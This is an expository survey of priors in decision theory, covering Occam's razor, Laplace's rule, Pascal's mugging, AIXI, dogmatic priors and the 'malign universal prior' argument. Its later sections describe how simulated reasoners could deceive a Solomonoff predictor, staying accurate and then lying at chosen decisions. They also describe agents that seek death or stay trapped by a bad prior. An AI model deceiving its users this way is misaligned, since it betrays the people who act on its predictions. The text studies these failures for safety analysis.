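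Evidence could correct the mistake. A hundred observations, each twice as probable if the plain payer is real, would bring the odds back to even. But if both payers predict people equally well, a demonstration of that ability won't help the agent tell which one is real. The agent needs to see whether somebody gets paid after carrying an umbrella on one of the special dates. Even then, an updateless agent might keep serving the contrived payer if that payer's reward depends on what the agent would do after seeing this evidence.

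The reversal also helps Pascal's mugger. Under the universal prior, the mugger gained nothing by reading out more random digits. With the weights reversed, each extra digit makes the promise ten times larger and ten times more probable, so its contribution to expected utility grows a hundredfold until the mugger reaches the end of the range.

An anti-Occamian prior favours one complete description of the world over a simpler one that excludes it. This doesn't mean that adding detail to a story makes it more probable, which would break the rules of probability. "He will give me some enormous number of days" is always at least as probable as "he will give me exactly this number".

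The example with two payers also leaves out the many other possible payers. A hundred extra bits are enough to specify any list of which of the next 100 wet days the agent must spend without an umbrella. There are 2^100 such lists, each demanded by a different possible payer, and a reversed prior would favour nearly all of these payers over the plain one. If they are about equally probable, no habit has more than about a 1 in 10^30 chance of satisfying the real one, so the agent may as well stay dry. The reversed prior is dangerous when the agent is considering only a few contrived payers, perhaps because one of them has just approached it.

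### Betting against the sunrise

Laplace's rule of succession says how strongly to expect an event that has happened s times in n trials. It gives the next occurrence a probability of

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that the event has the same unknown chance on every trial, and that all values of this chance are equally likely to begin with. The anti-Laplacian rule swaps the successes and failures:

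(n − s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 98 sunrises in 98 days, Laplace's rule assigns a probability of 99/100 to a sunrise the next day, and the reversed rule assigns 1/100. An agent using the reversed rule will therefore pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the sun doesn't rise.

| Sunrises so far, with no failures | Laplace's rule | Reversed rule | What the reversed agent will pay for the ticket |
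|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 cents |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 67 cents |
| 8 | 9/10 | 1/10 | 90 cents |
| 98 | 99/100 | 1/100 | 99 cents |
| 998 | 999/1,000 | 1/1,000 | 99.9 cents |

A bettor can sell the agent a new ticket every evening. If he charges the full price, he makes 50 cents on the first day, 99 cents on the 99th, and $359.52 over the first 365 days. An agent that used Laplace's rule and bought the same tickets at prices it considered fair would lose $5.48 over the same period.

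The agent's beliefs are coherent. Each evening, its probabilities for sunrise and no sunrise add up to 1. Multiplying the daily probabilities together gives a single prior over all possible sequences of days, and updating that prior by Bayes' theorem gives the agent's forecasts. This prior assigns 98 sunrises in a row a probability of 1 in 99!, or about 1 in 10^156, whereas Laplace's rule assigns them 1 in 99. The bettor hasn't made a Dutch book, because his profit depends on the sun rising. If it failed to rise on the 99th day, he would have to pay out $1 on a ticket he sold for 99 cents.

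It can be reasonable to expect a run to end. Suppose someone is certain that each sunrise depends on drawing a "yes" slip from a barrel that started with 99 slips marked "yes" and 99 marked "no", and that drawn slips are never put back. After 98 yeses, one yes and 99 noes remain, so this person also gives the next sunrise a probability of 1/100. But two more sunrises would prove this person wrong about the barrel, while the agent with the reversed rule would only become more confident that the sun won't rise the next day.

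That agent can't learn from its losses because its prior contains no alternative to the reversed rule. Suppose another agent starts 99 percent confident in the reversed rule and gives the remaining 1 percent to Laplace's. After n sunrises, Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds in favour of Laplace's rule by n!. After five days, that factor is 120, and the agent gives Laplace's rule a probability of about 55 percent. After ten days, the odds are more than 36,000 to 1 in its favour.

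### Appeals to past success

An anti-Laplacian agent won't be persuaded by the natural defence of Occam's razor and Laplace's rule, that they have worked, because it doesn't accept past success as a reason to expect more. Its own method has failed on all 98 days, so the reversed rule gives a probability of 99/100 that the method will work tomorrow, and each further failure raises that probability.

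The agent has this encouragement only while it keeps losing. If someone arranged for it to keep winning, an agent using the reversed rule would expect its winning streak to end and would have less and less reason to trust the method. A believer in Laplace's rule is in a better position, because success gives it more reason to trust its method. But this is a reason to prefer Laplace's rule only if we already want a method that supports itself by succeeding.

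Yudkowsky didn't claim to have an argument that would convince such minds. He thought we have to use our current ways of reasoning to examine those same ways of reasoning, and that this is different from refusing to question them. To decide whether to trust Occam's razor, he would look at how well it works and whether the universe seems like a place where it would work. He also pointed out that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains with reversed priors. He admitted that all of this relies on experience and on simple explanations. People who already trust experience therefore have a good reason to keep using the razor, but a mind with reversed priors has no reason to adopt it.

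Learning theory seems to offer a defence that doesn't depend on past success. If a simple rule fits the data we have, it will probably fit new data from the same source, because there are so few simple rules that it is unlikely any bad one would fit by luck. There are about two million programs of 20 bits or fewer. A rule that is wrong a tenth of the time has a 0.9^200 chance of getting 200 random cases right, which is about 7 in 10 billion. So the chance that any of the two million is that bad and still gets all 200 cases right is less than 0.2 percent.

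The statistician Cosma Shalizi has several objections to using such results to explain Occam's razor. One, reflected in the title of his note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), is that the calculation would be the same for any two million programs chosen before seeing the data, even if each were a million bits long. The protection comes from having considered few rules, whether or not they were simple.

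A commenter on *A Proof of Occam's Razor* recommended the philosopher Kevin Kelly's work, which argues that preferring simple theories gets us to the truth more efficiently. He reasons that a world can look simpler than it is for a long time, but not more complex. Suppose an investigator wants to find out whether the sun will ever fail to rise. If she starts by supposing that it always rises, she will change her mind at most once, when it fails. If she starts by supposing that it will fail some day, she must eventually give that up in case it never does, and then she may have to change back. This is a good reason to start with the simpler theory, but it doesn't make that theory more probable, as the 2010 post's author also pointed out after reading some of Kelly's work. Kelly's argument therefore wouldn't determine what the anti-Laplacian should pay for a ticket.

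### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show, roughly, that every learning method does equally well when averaged over all the ways the world could be. This makes it hard to defend any of these rules without making assumptions about the world. For example, there are 2^99 possible sequences of sunrises and failures over 99 days. After 98 sunrises, only two remain, one with a sunrise on the last day and one without. If we count all sequences equally, predicting a sunrise is no better than predicting a failure.

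David Wolpert, who proved several of these theorems, gives a starker example in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Scientist A tests her favourite learning algorithms on held-out data and uses the one that does best, which is called cross-validation. Scientist B tests the same algorithms but uses the one that does *worst*. The theorems imply that we have no reason to prefer A's conclusions to B's unless we make assumptions about the world. Wolpert infers that scientists who rely on cross-validation must be implicitly favouring some priors over others.

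The theorems don't favour B either, so they don't support anti-Occamian priors. Counting all the sequences equally is itself a strange prior, on which each day is a separate coin toss and nobody could learn from experience. Anyone who thinks the past is evidence about the future, whether they expect patterns to continue or reverse, has already rejected that prior.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argue that the theorems treat learning algorithms as if they used only data. Many standard algorithms also need the user to supply a model that expresses assumptions about the problem. Learning theory can then show that the algorithm does well relative to that model. In the sunrise case, someone who assumes the sun has a fixed chance of rising has good reason to use Laplace's rule, but the rule doesn't justify the assumption.

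In a similar discussion in 2009, a commenter on *Don't be pathologically mugged* wrote that there is "No Free Lunch", since for every algorithm one can create a problem on which it does poorly, and that decisions based on "pathological priors" tend to lose. Another commenter agreed and concluded that it was a mistake to look for a truly general intelligence, and that it would be better to build one "with priors slanted toward this universe". The reply was that it's hard to imagine an intelligence that could deal optimally with both this universe and an "anti-Occamian" one. That was the only use of the word in the discussion, and it described a universe rather than a prior.

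When someone asked what an inaccurate prior was, the first commenter described a jar of eight balls. You draw three without putting them back, and all three are red. You know that each of the other five is red or blue, but not that all five are blue. Laplace's rule gives the next ball a 4/5 chance of being red and the reversed rule gives it 1/5, so the reversed rule is closer to the truth. But this is bad luck more than a bad prior. The commenter seems to have realised this, because they started looking for a word for evidence that happens to be misleading.

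### What Solomonoff's prior contributes

Solomonoff's universal prior seems to offer a way around the no-free-lunch theorems, since it covers every computable pattern. Marcus Hutter claims in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* that the prior's bias towards simple environments makes it superior to all other priors. The preprint *General Mathematical Proof of Occam's Razor* (2025) credits a theorem by Leonid Levin with doing much to make a rigorous proof possible. By Levin's theorem, if we feed random bits to a suitable computer, the chance of getting a particular output is roughly 2 to the minus the length of the shortest program for it. The many long programs that produce the same output therefore can't contribute much more probability in total than the shortest one does. But the random bits already give short programs more weight, and an anti-Occamian would not accept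 that starting point.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, argues that simplicity isn't what makes the universal prior reliable. Suppose we combine a list of forecasting methods by giving each method i a positive weight w(i) and averaging. If Pᵢ(x) is the probability that method i gives to a sequence of observations x, the mixture gives it

M(x) = Σ w(i) × Pᵢ(x) ≥ w(i) × Pᵢ(x)

where the inequality holds because no term in the sum is negative. Now score each method by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability it gave to what happened. A forecast of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a forecast of 1/100 costs about 6.6 bits if the event occurs. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that

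loss of M ≤ loss of method i + log₂(1 ÷ w(i))

So the mixture never does much worse than any method in it, whatever happens. If one of the methods uses the true probabilities, the mixture's forecasts also converge to them with probability 1. These guarantees require only that every weight be positive, not that simpler methods have larger weights.

In the sunrise example, even a small weight on Laplace's rule avoids most of the reversed rule's loss. Over 98 sunrises, the reversed rule loses about 518 bits in total, while Laplace's rule loses 6.6. The agent who gave Laplace's rule a weight of 1 percent loses at most log₂(100), or about 6.6, bits more than Laplace's rule does.

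The same reasoning limits what an agent loses by favouring complexity. If it swaps the weights of the plain payer and the contrived payer and leaves everything else alone, no weight falls by a factor of more than 2^100. Its total log loss can therefore exceed that of the unswapped prior by at most 100 bits, however long it goes on observing. An anti-Occamian agent that gives every hypothesis some weight will learn in the end, whereas an anti-Laplacian with no alternative to its rule loses more every day. (Reversing the order of a much larger part of the prior could of course cost far more than 100 bits.)

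Sterkenburg also points out that one can define the same class of universal priors without starting from coin tosses or giving short programs a special role. Simplicity is relative to a way of describing things, just as high probability is relative to a prior. A commenter on *A Proof of Occam's Razor* imagined a creature that gives less weight to hypotheses with more "foobity". If the creature has no other notion of complexity, it will think it follows Occam's razor. An anti-Occamian prior is therefore backwards only by a measure of complexity that the agent itself might not use.

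These guarantees also don't carry over to any agent that could exist. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable forecasting method is reliable for every computable sequence. For any such method, we can construct a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next outcome to which the method gives a probability of 1/2 or less. For Laplace's rule, one such sequence is a sun that rises every other day. The rule's forecasts never come to match this pattern, and on every second day they favor the wrong outcome, so the reversed rule does slightly better here.

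An agent could use a computable approximation to the universal prior, but then evidence may no longer correct a bad starting prior. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) grants that different versions of the universal prior almost surely come to agree as evidence accumulates, but shows that their computable approximations do not always agree. Two agents using such approximations may therefore start with opposite preferences and keep them. Sterkenburg concludes that every learning method we can use has a bias, and that the useful question is which situations the bias suits.

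We can infer little from even the 100-bit limit about how an agent will fare with contrived payers. Log loss measures how well the agent predicts what it observes, and it weights forecasts equally whether a million units or one dollar is at stake. If the two payers behave identically until one of them pays, the agent has no evidence to tell them apart when it decides what to do, so it could lose the million units before incurring even one of the 100 bits of log loss.

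## Simplicity priors that still mislead an agent, from 2015

Bets don't affect whether the sun rises, so even an agent with the reversed rule sees how its forecasts turn out. But an agent often learns what an action leads to only by taking it. Even a universal prior can lead an agent to avoid an action, and the agent then never sees the evidence that would correct the prior.

### AIXI

The clearest results concern AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 by combining Solomonoff's prior with the maximisation of expected reward. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, meaning programs that determine how likely each percept is given what the agent has done so far. AIXI gives every computable environment a positive weight and averages their predictions into a universal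 mixture, written ξ. The value of a policy in an environment is its expected average reward per step there, with later steps counting for less so that the total stays finite. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in ξ.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains the sense in which AIXI is optimal. Other agents may do better in particular environments, but none gets more reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's prior. As *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) points out, this is true by definition, so the value of the guarantee depends on how good the prior is.

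AIXI is safe from Pascal's mugger in one respect. No policy can have a value above 1, so nobody can promise it an astronomical reward, and the expected utilities that diverged in de Blanc's theorems always exist. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets AIXI pursue other utility functions, but they have to be continuous to guarantee that a best policy exists. Roughly, continuity means that events far enough in the future can make only a tiny difference to utility. With finitely many possible actions and percepts, a continuous utility function is also bounded.

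### Changing the reference machine

The reference computer in this work is a universal Turing machine, which can run the programs of any other Turing machine. Machine B can run machine A's programs if we put a translator in front of them. If the translator takes 10 bits, each program becomes at most 10 bits longer, and its weight falls by a factor of at most 1,024. By the argument from log loss, switching from A to B therefore adds at most about 10 bits to a forecaster's total loss, however long the forecasting goes on.

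Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a simplicity prior does not protect AIXI from being misled, by constructing universal machines on which the agent behaves absurdly.

One of these machines produces the "indifference prior", for an agent that has two actions and lives for a fixed number of steps, m. Every program on this machine starts with m extra bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 0, the environment receives the action the agent took, and if it is 1, the environment receives the other action.

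Suppose an agent lives for one step in an environment that gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for pulling the right. On the new machine, this environment has two equally long versions, one of which rewards the right lever instead, so pulling either lever has an expected reward of 0.5. The same is true of every other environment. Living longer doesn't help, because a separate bit governs each step, and what the agent learns at one step doesn't help it predict the next. Every policy is therefore optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

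This is close to the result people hoped for, in which every No-mega cancels out against its opposite. The cancelling is exact here, but it also applies to ordinary rewards, so the agent has no more reason to carry an umbrella than to pay Omega.

Leike and Hutter accept that the machine is unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, where m is the agent's lifetime in steps, so for a life of a million steps, even the simplest environment takes more than a million bits to describe. The result also fails if the agent lives longer than the machine's designer planned.

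### The dogmatic prior

Their other construction needs far fewer extra bits. Choose any computable policy π, however foolish, and a small number ε. Now imagine a punishing environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. Combine the two:

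ξ′ = ½ × (punishing environment) + (ε/2) × ξ

ξ′ includes ξ, so it still gives every computable environment a positive weight and counts as a universal mixture. But it favours the punishing environment by odds of 1 to ε. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ the dogmatic prior, because fear of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary ideology.

The theorem covers any history in which the agent has followed π so far. If the value of continuing to follow π from that point, estimated with the ordinary mixture ξ, is greater than ε, then π's next action is the only optimal one under the dogmatic prior.

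To see why, compare the agent's options. If it continues with π, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture agree about what will happen, so it expects V. If it does anything else, it gets 0 in the punishing environment and at most 1 otherwise, so it expects at most

ε ÷ (1 + ε)

which is less than ε and therefore less than V.

Suppose the left lever always gives a reward of 0.3 and the right lever always gives 0.9. The policy π always pulls the left lever, and ε is 0.01, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing environment. Suppose also that the ordinary mixture already predicts both rewards correctly.

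| | Punishing environment (99.01%) | Ordinary mixture (0.99%) | Expected reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling left | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Switch to the right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0089 |

The agent receives 0.3 each time it pulls the left lever, as both hypotheses predict, so the odds are still 100 to 1 after a million pulls. Pulling the right lever once would give it 0.9 and refute the punishing hypothesis, but the agent never does. It would try the right lever only if it came to expect less than about 0.0089 per step from the left one, because it would then lose very little if it were punished.

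Unlike in Pascal's mugging, the threatened loss is only 0.3 per step, and the prior makes it almost certain.

The agent's forecasts of its own reward are accurate, because AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. Here it expects 0.3 and gets 0.3. By Leike and Hutter's figures, translating the ordinary machine's programs for the dogmatic one takes log₂(1/ε) bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits here. A forecaster who switched machines would therefore lose at most about 7 bits in total, whereas the agent at the levers loses 0.6 in reward at every step for as long as it runs.

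The policy π can do worse than guessing at random. If it predicts only every third bit correctly, an agent that receives 1 for each correct prediction will average 1/3, while tossing a coin would average 1/2. With a suitable choice of universal Turing machine, AIXI can also do nothing.

Ruling out such machines as unnatural moves the problem to the choice of reference machine, as Leike and Hutter note. One such rule would require the chosen machine and some ordinary reference machine to have short translators in both directions. Even this may not exclude the dogmatic machine, because one of the translators mainly has to describe π and ε, and "always pull left" is a very short description.

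We have a better answer if we already trust some reference machine. On that machine, the punishing environment would normally need extra bits to describe π and the punishment. With ten extra bits, it would be about a thousand times less probable than the same world without punishment, and the agent at the levers ignores it unless the odds in its favour exceed 2 to 1. The same reply worked against No-mega when both predictors offered the same prize. The dogmatic prior is anti-Occamian about these two environments relative to the trusted machine, although it is Occamian relative to its own machine.

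### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Pareto optimality can be defined without choosing a machine, but it gives no grounds for criticising the lever-puller. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever universal prior it uses. Leike and Hutter showed that *every* policy is Pareto optimal if we consider all computable environments.

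Suppose a rival policy does better than π in some environment. The two must then choose different actions after some history that both could have produced. We can construct an environment that reproduces the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent's next action matches π's, and 0 otherwise. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to contain one finite history and one action. π does better than its rival there, so the rival isn't at least as good as π in every environment.

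With this recipe, we can invent a benefactor for any policy, just as we can invent a payer who fines any procedure. To call the lever-puller foolish, we have to say that its benefactors are improbable, and that judgment depends on the prior.

A score that averages over environments has the same problem. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its value in ξ, so AIXI gets the highest score when it and the score use the same machine. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior, its score on the ordinary machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum on some machine.

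### Forcing the agent to explore

A single pull of the right lever would correct the agent, so a trainer could force it to pull that lever once. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the point about dogmatic priors and says that adding exploration can alleviate the problem. One way to add exploration is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. At odds of 100 to 1 against the ordinary mixture, the agent would pick it about once in 101 draws and discover the better lever.

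This works for the levers, but a fixed period of exploration doesn't cure every dogmatic prior. Suppose the trainer makes the agent try everything for 1,000 steps. The prior might instead favor an environment that allows any action during those steps and punishes departures from π from step 1,001 on. Training would give the agent no evidence against this environment. When training ends, the agent has learned that the right lever used to give a reward of 0.9, but it is still 99 percent sure that pulling it now leads to hell, so it goes back to the left one.

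An agent that never stops exploring can avoid this. One example that Leike and Hutter discuss is BayesExp, a policy that Tor Lattimore devised in 2013. The average gap between the value BayesExp achieves and the best value still available to it tends to zero in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by falling into a trap where no action can earn any reward, because earning nothing is then optimal.

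Real hazards can look exactly like the dogmatic prior's threat. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define an agent's death as the point after which it receives no more percepts. They prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, death is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. As AIXI survives longer, its estimate of the chance that it will die on its current course falls towards zero, even if the true chance is high. But it may go on believing that actions it never takes are deadly.

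(The threat also depends on how one writes down the rewards. If they run from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, death becomes the best available outcome. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment will then seek certain death whenever it can. Hell, as the dogmatic prior defines it, would attract such an agent.)

A trainer therefore has to decide whether the agent's fear is justified. Let q be the trainer's own probability that the right lever destroys the agent. Forcing one pull is worthwhile if

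(1 − q) × 0.9 > 0.3

that is, if q is below two thirds. With one lever that everybody knows to be harmless, the decision is easy. But if there are 1,000 untried actions and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being fatal, an agent that tries them all has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving. Exploration replaces the agent's prior with the trainer's in deciding what is safe to try.

A misleading prior matters much less in some environments. Leike and Hutter mention a class in which the agent can always get back to where it was before a mistake. An agent that maximises expected reward in these environments, and becomes more patient over time, ends up acting optimally without forced exploration. So exploration works well against a bad prior when mistakes can be undone, but the agent still needs a good prior when they can't.

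In recent work, *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes an agent that predicts the rewards its actions will bring without modelling the environment that produces them. The agent still needs a prior over ways of predicting those rewards, so its designer still has to choose one.

### Reasoners inside simple programs

A dogmatic prior requires someone to choose a strange machine, but in a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior might contain threats even if nobody has tampered with the machine. Xu (2020) expanded the argument and answered objections to it in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*.

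*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation where the argument would matter. Someone is going to think for a year in a sealed room and then write down an answer. Others give a record of a sensor's readings to a predictor that uses the universal prior, and ask it what that person will write. They act on the prediction without waiting for the year to pass.

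One program that makes the prediction simulates our universe and reads off what the person writes. Another simulates a different universe, in which intelligent beings have evolved and are simulating ours. A roundabout program like the second can be shorter, even though it sounds far more complicated. Xu illustrates this with a made-up version of the programming language Python that requires every letter to be typed ten times. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and one command runs quoted text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any long program is therefore to type that command, with each letter repeated ten times, and put a normal program in quotation marks.

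A universe that produces reasoners may likewise need only a short description. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, and it can produce very complex patterns. Xu guesses that 16 bytes would specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way of reading off some cell as output. He puts the plausible range at 10 to 1,000 bytes. By comparison, he thinks the observations leading up to an important decision contain at least a million bytes of information, which every successful program has to account for. The universal prior penalises programs only for their length, not for how long they take to run.

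The reasoners might discover that their physics is simple, and infer that their universe has a noticeable weight in other beings' universal priors. To influence those beings, the reasoners could simulate them, find places in their own universe that a short program would probably read as output, and write accurate predictions there. When the beings face an important decision, the reasoners could write whatever prediction will get them what they want.

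Suppose the honest program and the reasoners' program have agreed about everything so far, and the reasoners' is 10 bits shorter. The predictor then favours the reasoners' answer by 1,024 to 1. The real answer later refutes their program, but people have already acted on the prediction. The predictor's log loss on that answer is about 10 bits. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* thought that the bounds on total error rule out such manipulation. Another replied that the reasoners can stay well within the bounds by being accurate nearly all the time and choosing carefully when to be wrong. The reply seems right. If the honest program is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows up to 1,000 bits of loss, and one 10-bit error at the wrong moment may be enough for the manipulation to succeed.

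This also weakens the best reply to No-mega, which is that describing a contrived payer takes extra bits. Here the program contains only simple physics and a starting state, and the payer evolves from them, so nobody has to describe it.

### Whether the reasoners' program could be shorter

*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, a 2025 reassessment by a former sceptic, lists the argument's assumptions. The reasoners live in Adversaria, and the people using the prior live in Predictoria. Adversaria has to be simple and evolve intelligent life by itself, since specifying the intelligence directly would take too many bits. Intelligent life probably has to evolve fairly early, because pointing to a very late moment might also take many bits, though Xu is less worried about this because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Adversaria's inhabitants must care a great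 deal about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them. They may also have to coordinate with any similar civilisations. Predictoria has to be computable, and the predictor there must be able to work out at least roughly what Adversaria will do.

Even then, the reasoners' program needs enough weight to rival the honest one. Wei Dai, whom the post quotes, supposes that both universes have the same physics and that Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria. Each simulation should then have roughly the same weight as the real Predictoria, so together they far outweigh it. A commenter denies that running a trillion simulations multiplies Adversaria's weight by a trillion. This seems right if the program has to specify which simulation to read. Specifying one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which divides each simulation's weight by about a trillion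 and cancels the gain from running so many.

Adversaria's more promising advantage is in finding the sensor. The universal prior includes no assumption that anybody is using it, so the observations could come from the inside of a star, and the honest program needs bits to pick out one sensor on one planet. Adversaria's inhabitants would simulate only places where somebody makes decisions, which narrows the search without lengthening their program.

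Xu estimates how much they could gain by being selective. If they care only about universes whose version of the prior gives them a large weight, that might leave between one in a million and one in a billion universes. If one decision in a thousand is important, focusing on those decisions gains them another factor of 1,000. The combined advantage is a factor of between a billion and a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits. These are guesses, and an error of ten bits changes the odds about a thousandfold.

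### Objections

An early objection was that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. Xu replies that the reasoners come up with the plan to cheat on their own, so it isn't written into the program and adds no bits.

The reasoners would also have to find the output, which is harder to explain. *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, a critique of Christiano, points out that nothing inside a simulated universe reveals which part of it the program copies to the outside. Even if the reasoners knew everything else about a machine with 80 possible output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, they would face 3^80 possibilities. Christiano answered that they could control many likely channels at once and ignore those they can't influence. He added that a program reading off a particular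 camera on Earth has to find an output too, and that a signal built to be conspicuous should be easier to pick out than a random camera.

That reply helps if the honest program is at least as hard to specify as the conspicuous signal, which Christiano thinks is overwhelmingly likely. The critic thought that reasoners who know so little about their output would have little reason to devote any resources to influencing it. Whether they have reason to try depends on how much they want to influence other universes and how many resources an attempt would take.

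*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a post from August 2024, makes a different objection. No program can calculate the universal prior, so reasoners inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such people would want answers quickly and favour fast programs. They would give little weight to a program that has to run a whole universe before making its first prediction.

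Someone replied that an expert can manipulate a government without building a copy of it, just by guessing what it looks for in its advisers. The reasoners might similarly predict roughly what a user of the prior would do. The post's author answered that a small departure from an ideal can have large effects. Aircraft designers, for instance, can't ignore the thin layer of air next to a wing. The objection leaves the ideal prior suspect, but makes it doubtful that anything people could build would have the same problem.

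But penalising slow programs may not be enough. A commenter reviewing Xu's post imagined a being of godlike intelligence that wakes up in a magic circle with no memories. Wizards ask it to save their world. It soon understands that world's laws, but it also wants to know why it is the being in the circle and not a milkmaid or a lump of water. Its best explanation is that someone is simulating its point of view, so it starts doing what it thinks the simulators want. The commenter concluded that the danger applies to any sufficiently powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and whose hypotheses are directly about its own observations. Another commenter found this an odd way to reason and couldn't imagine being 95 percent confident in any such argument.

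The reasoners' influence might cancel out, since different civilisations would want different things. Xu replies that weights fall so quickly with length that one simple civilisation might dominate any given decision. If a hundred were equally influential, each could act with a 1 percent chance, so that they rarely interfered with each other. A commenter on the 2025 post added that an agent can't infer what its simulators value just from being in a simulation. The post's author thought there might be some regularities in what such civilisations want, which would push in a common direction.

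Experience may also be evidence against the reasoners' program. If they would interfere at half of all important decisions, ten such decisions without interference would make their program about 1,000 times less probable relative to the honest one. Wei Dai suggested that the reasoners could keep starting new simulations based on a history without interference, so that some version of the threat always remains. The post's author still guessed that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

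Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice of machine can trap AIXI, but nobody has proved anything comparable about Adversaria. The argument about Adversaria depends on comparing the lengths of two programs that nobody can write down, one for the reasoners' universe and one for finding our sensor in ours. It does show that simplicity alone doesn't guarantee a prior without a payer.

One commenter on the 2025 post proposed that an agent ignore the reasoners, as functional decision theory recommends doing with blackmailers. The reasoners will simulate an agent only if they expect to influence it, so they have no reason to simulate one that would ignore them. Another commenter objected that an agent can't ignore its own beliefs. Its model of the world would begin to predict that most of the available actions lead to disaster, with nothing recognisable as a threat, and the agent has to use that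 model to decide what to do.

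## Penalties, caps and ignored probabilities up to 2026

The designer of an agent that has to act on its beliefs can try to give it beliefs that assign little expected value to a mugger's offers. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a prior of this kind in response to Pascal's mugging. Other writers leave the probabilities unchanged and either cap utility or tell the agent to ignore very small chances.

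### A penalty for influence

Hanson's suggestion begins with a count. If one person decides the fate of N others, those N people can't all be in the same powerful position. Someone who doesn't yet know who they are should therefore give themselves only about a 1 in N chance of being the one who decides. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Pascal's Muggle*, calls this a leverage penalty, because it makes a hypothesis less probable in proportion to the number of people it says you can affect. (He lets up to ten people share responsibility for an event and up to ten decisions settle each person's fate, so his limit is 100 in N. With numbers this large, the extra factor hardly matters.)

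Suppose the shortest program for the mugger's story, including the promised number of lives N, is K bits long. Under the universal prior alone, the promise is worth N × 2^(−K) lives. With the leverage penalty, it is worth

N × (1/N) × 2^(−K) = 2^(−K)

so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. If the story takes 100 bits, the offer is worth far less than a billionth of a life.

The agent needs both penalties. With the leverage penalty alone, every offer to save N lives for $5 would be worth one life, however absurd the story. In one of Yudkowsky's dialogues, the agent haggles with the mugger and buys a five-hundredth of the promised lives for a penny. The sum of expected utilities wouldn't converge either, since promises of N, N + 1, N + 2 lives and so on would each add one life to it. With both penalties, each promise adds its program weight, and these weights add up to no more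 than 1.

Probabilities can add up to 1 without shrinking this fast for every N. Because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no limit, an agent can't give *every* large N a probability of at least 1/N, but it can do so for numbers like 3↑↑↑↑3, which are rare but have short descriptions.

A penalty that counts people also misses some offers. Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to Pascal himself, so only one person benefits. Another mugger might offer to make N paperclips for an agent that cares about them. Paperclips can't decide anything, so it isn't surprising that the decision falls to the agent. Yudkowsky suggests that one could count nodes in a network of causes and effects instead of people, which would presumably also cover very long lives and very large piles of paperclips.

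The penalty also applies to bystanders who overhear the mugger. One reader wondered whether they could believe him, since they have no special influence themselves. But in a universe of N people, standing next to the person with the influence is about as unlikely as being that person.

### The agent who can't believe its eyes

The title of *Pascal's Muggle* refers to what the penalty might do to an agent that meets a genuine benefactor. A stranger offers to save a googolplex (10 to the power of 10^100) lives for $5. The agent puts the chance that it could help so many people at 1 in a googolplex and refuses. The stranger then tears a burning hole in the sky, through which the agent sees a picture of him at a keyboard, with a button that will save everyone.

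The agent still refuses. It would need about 3 × 10^100 bits of evidence to bring the odds to even, and no sense organ could deliver that much in a lifetime. The chance that its neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the scene would always be greater than 1 in a googolplex. A few days later, a colleague shows the agent some simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly. They also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people, whose existence would depend on what we do now. The agent therefore has to reject the equations, however well they fit the data.

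This doesn't happen with numbers the size of the known universe. Yudkowsky uses 10^80 as a rough figure for the centuries of life that galaxies within our reach could support. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, and he puts the prior probability of being among the few on whom all that life depends at around 10^(−68). Overcoming that prior takes 226 bits of evidence, which someone can get by looking around a room that only an inhabitant of Earth would be likely to see.

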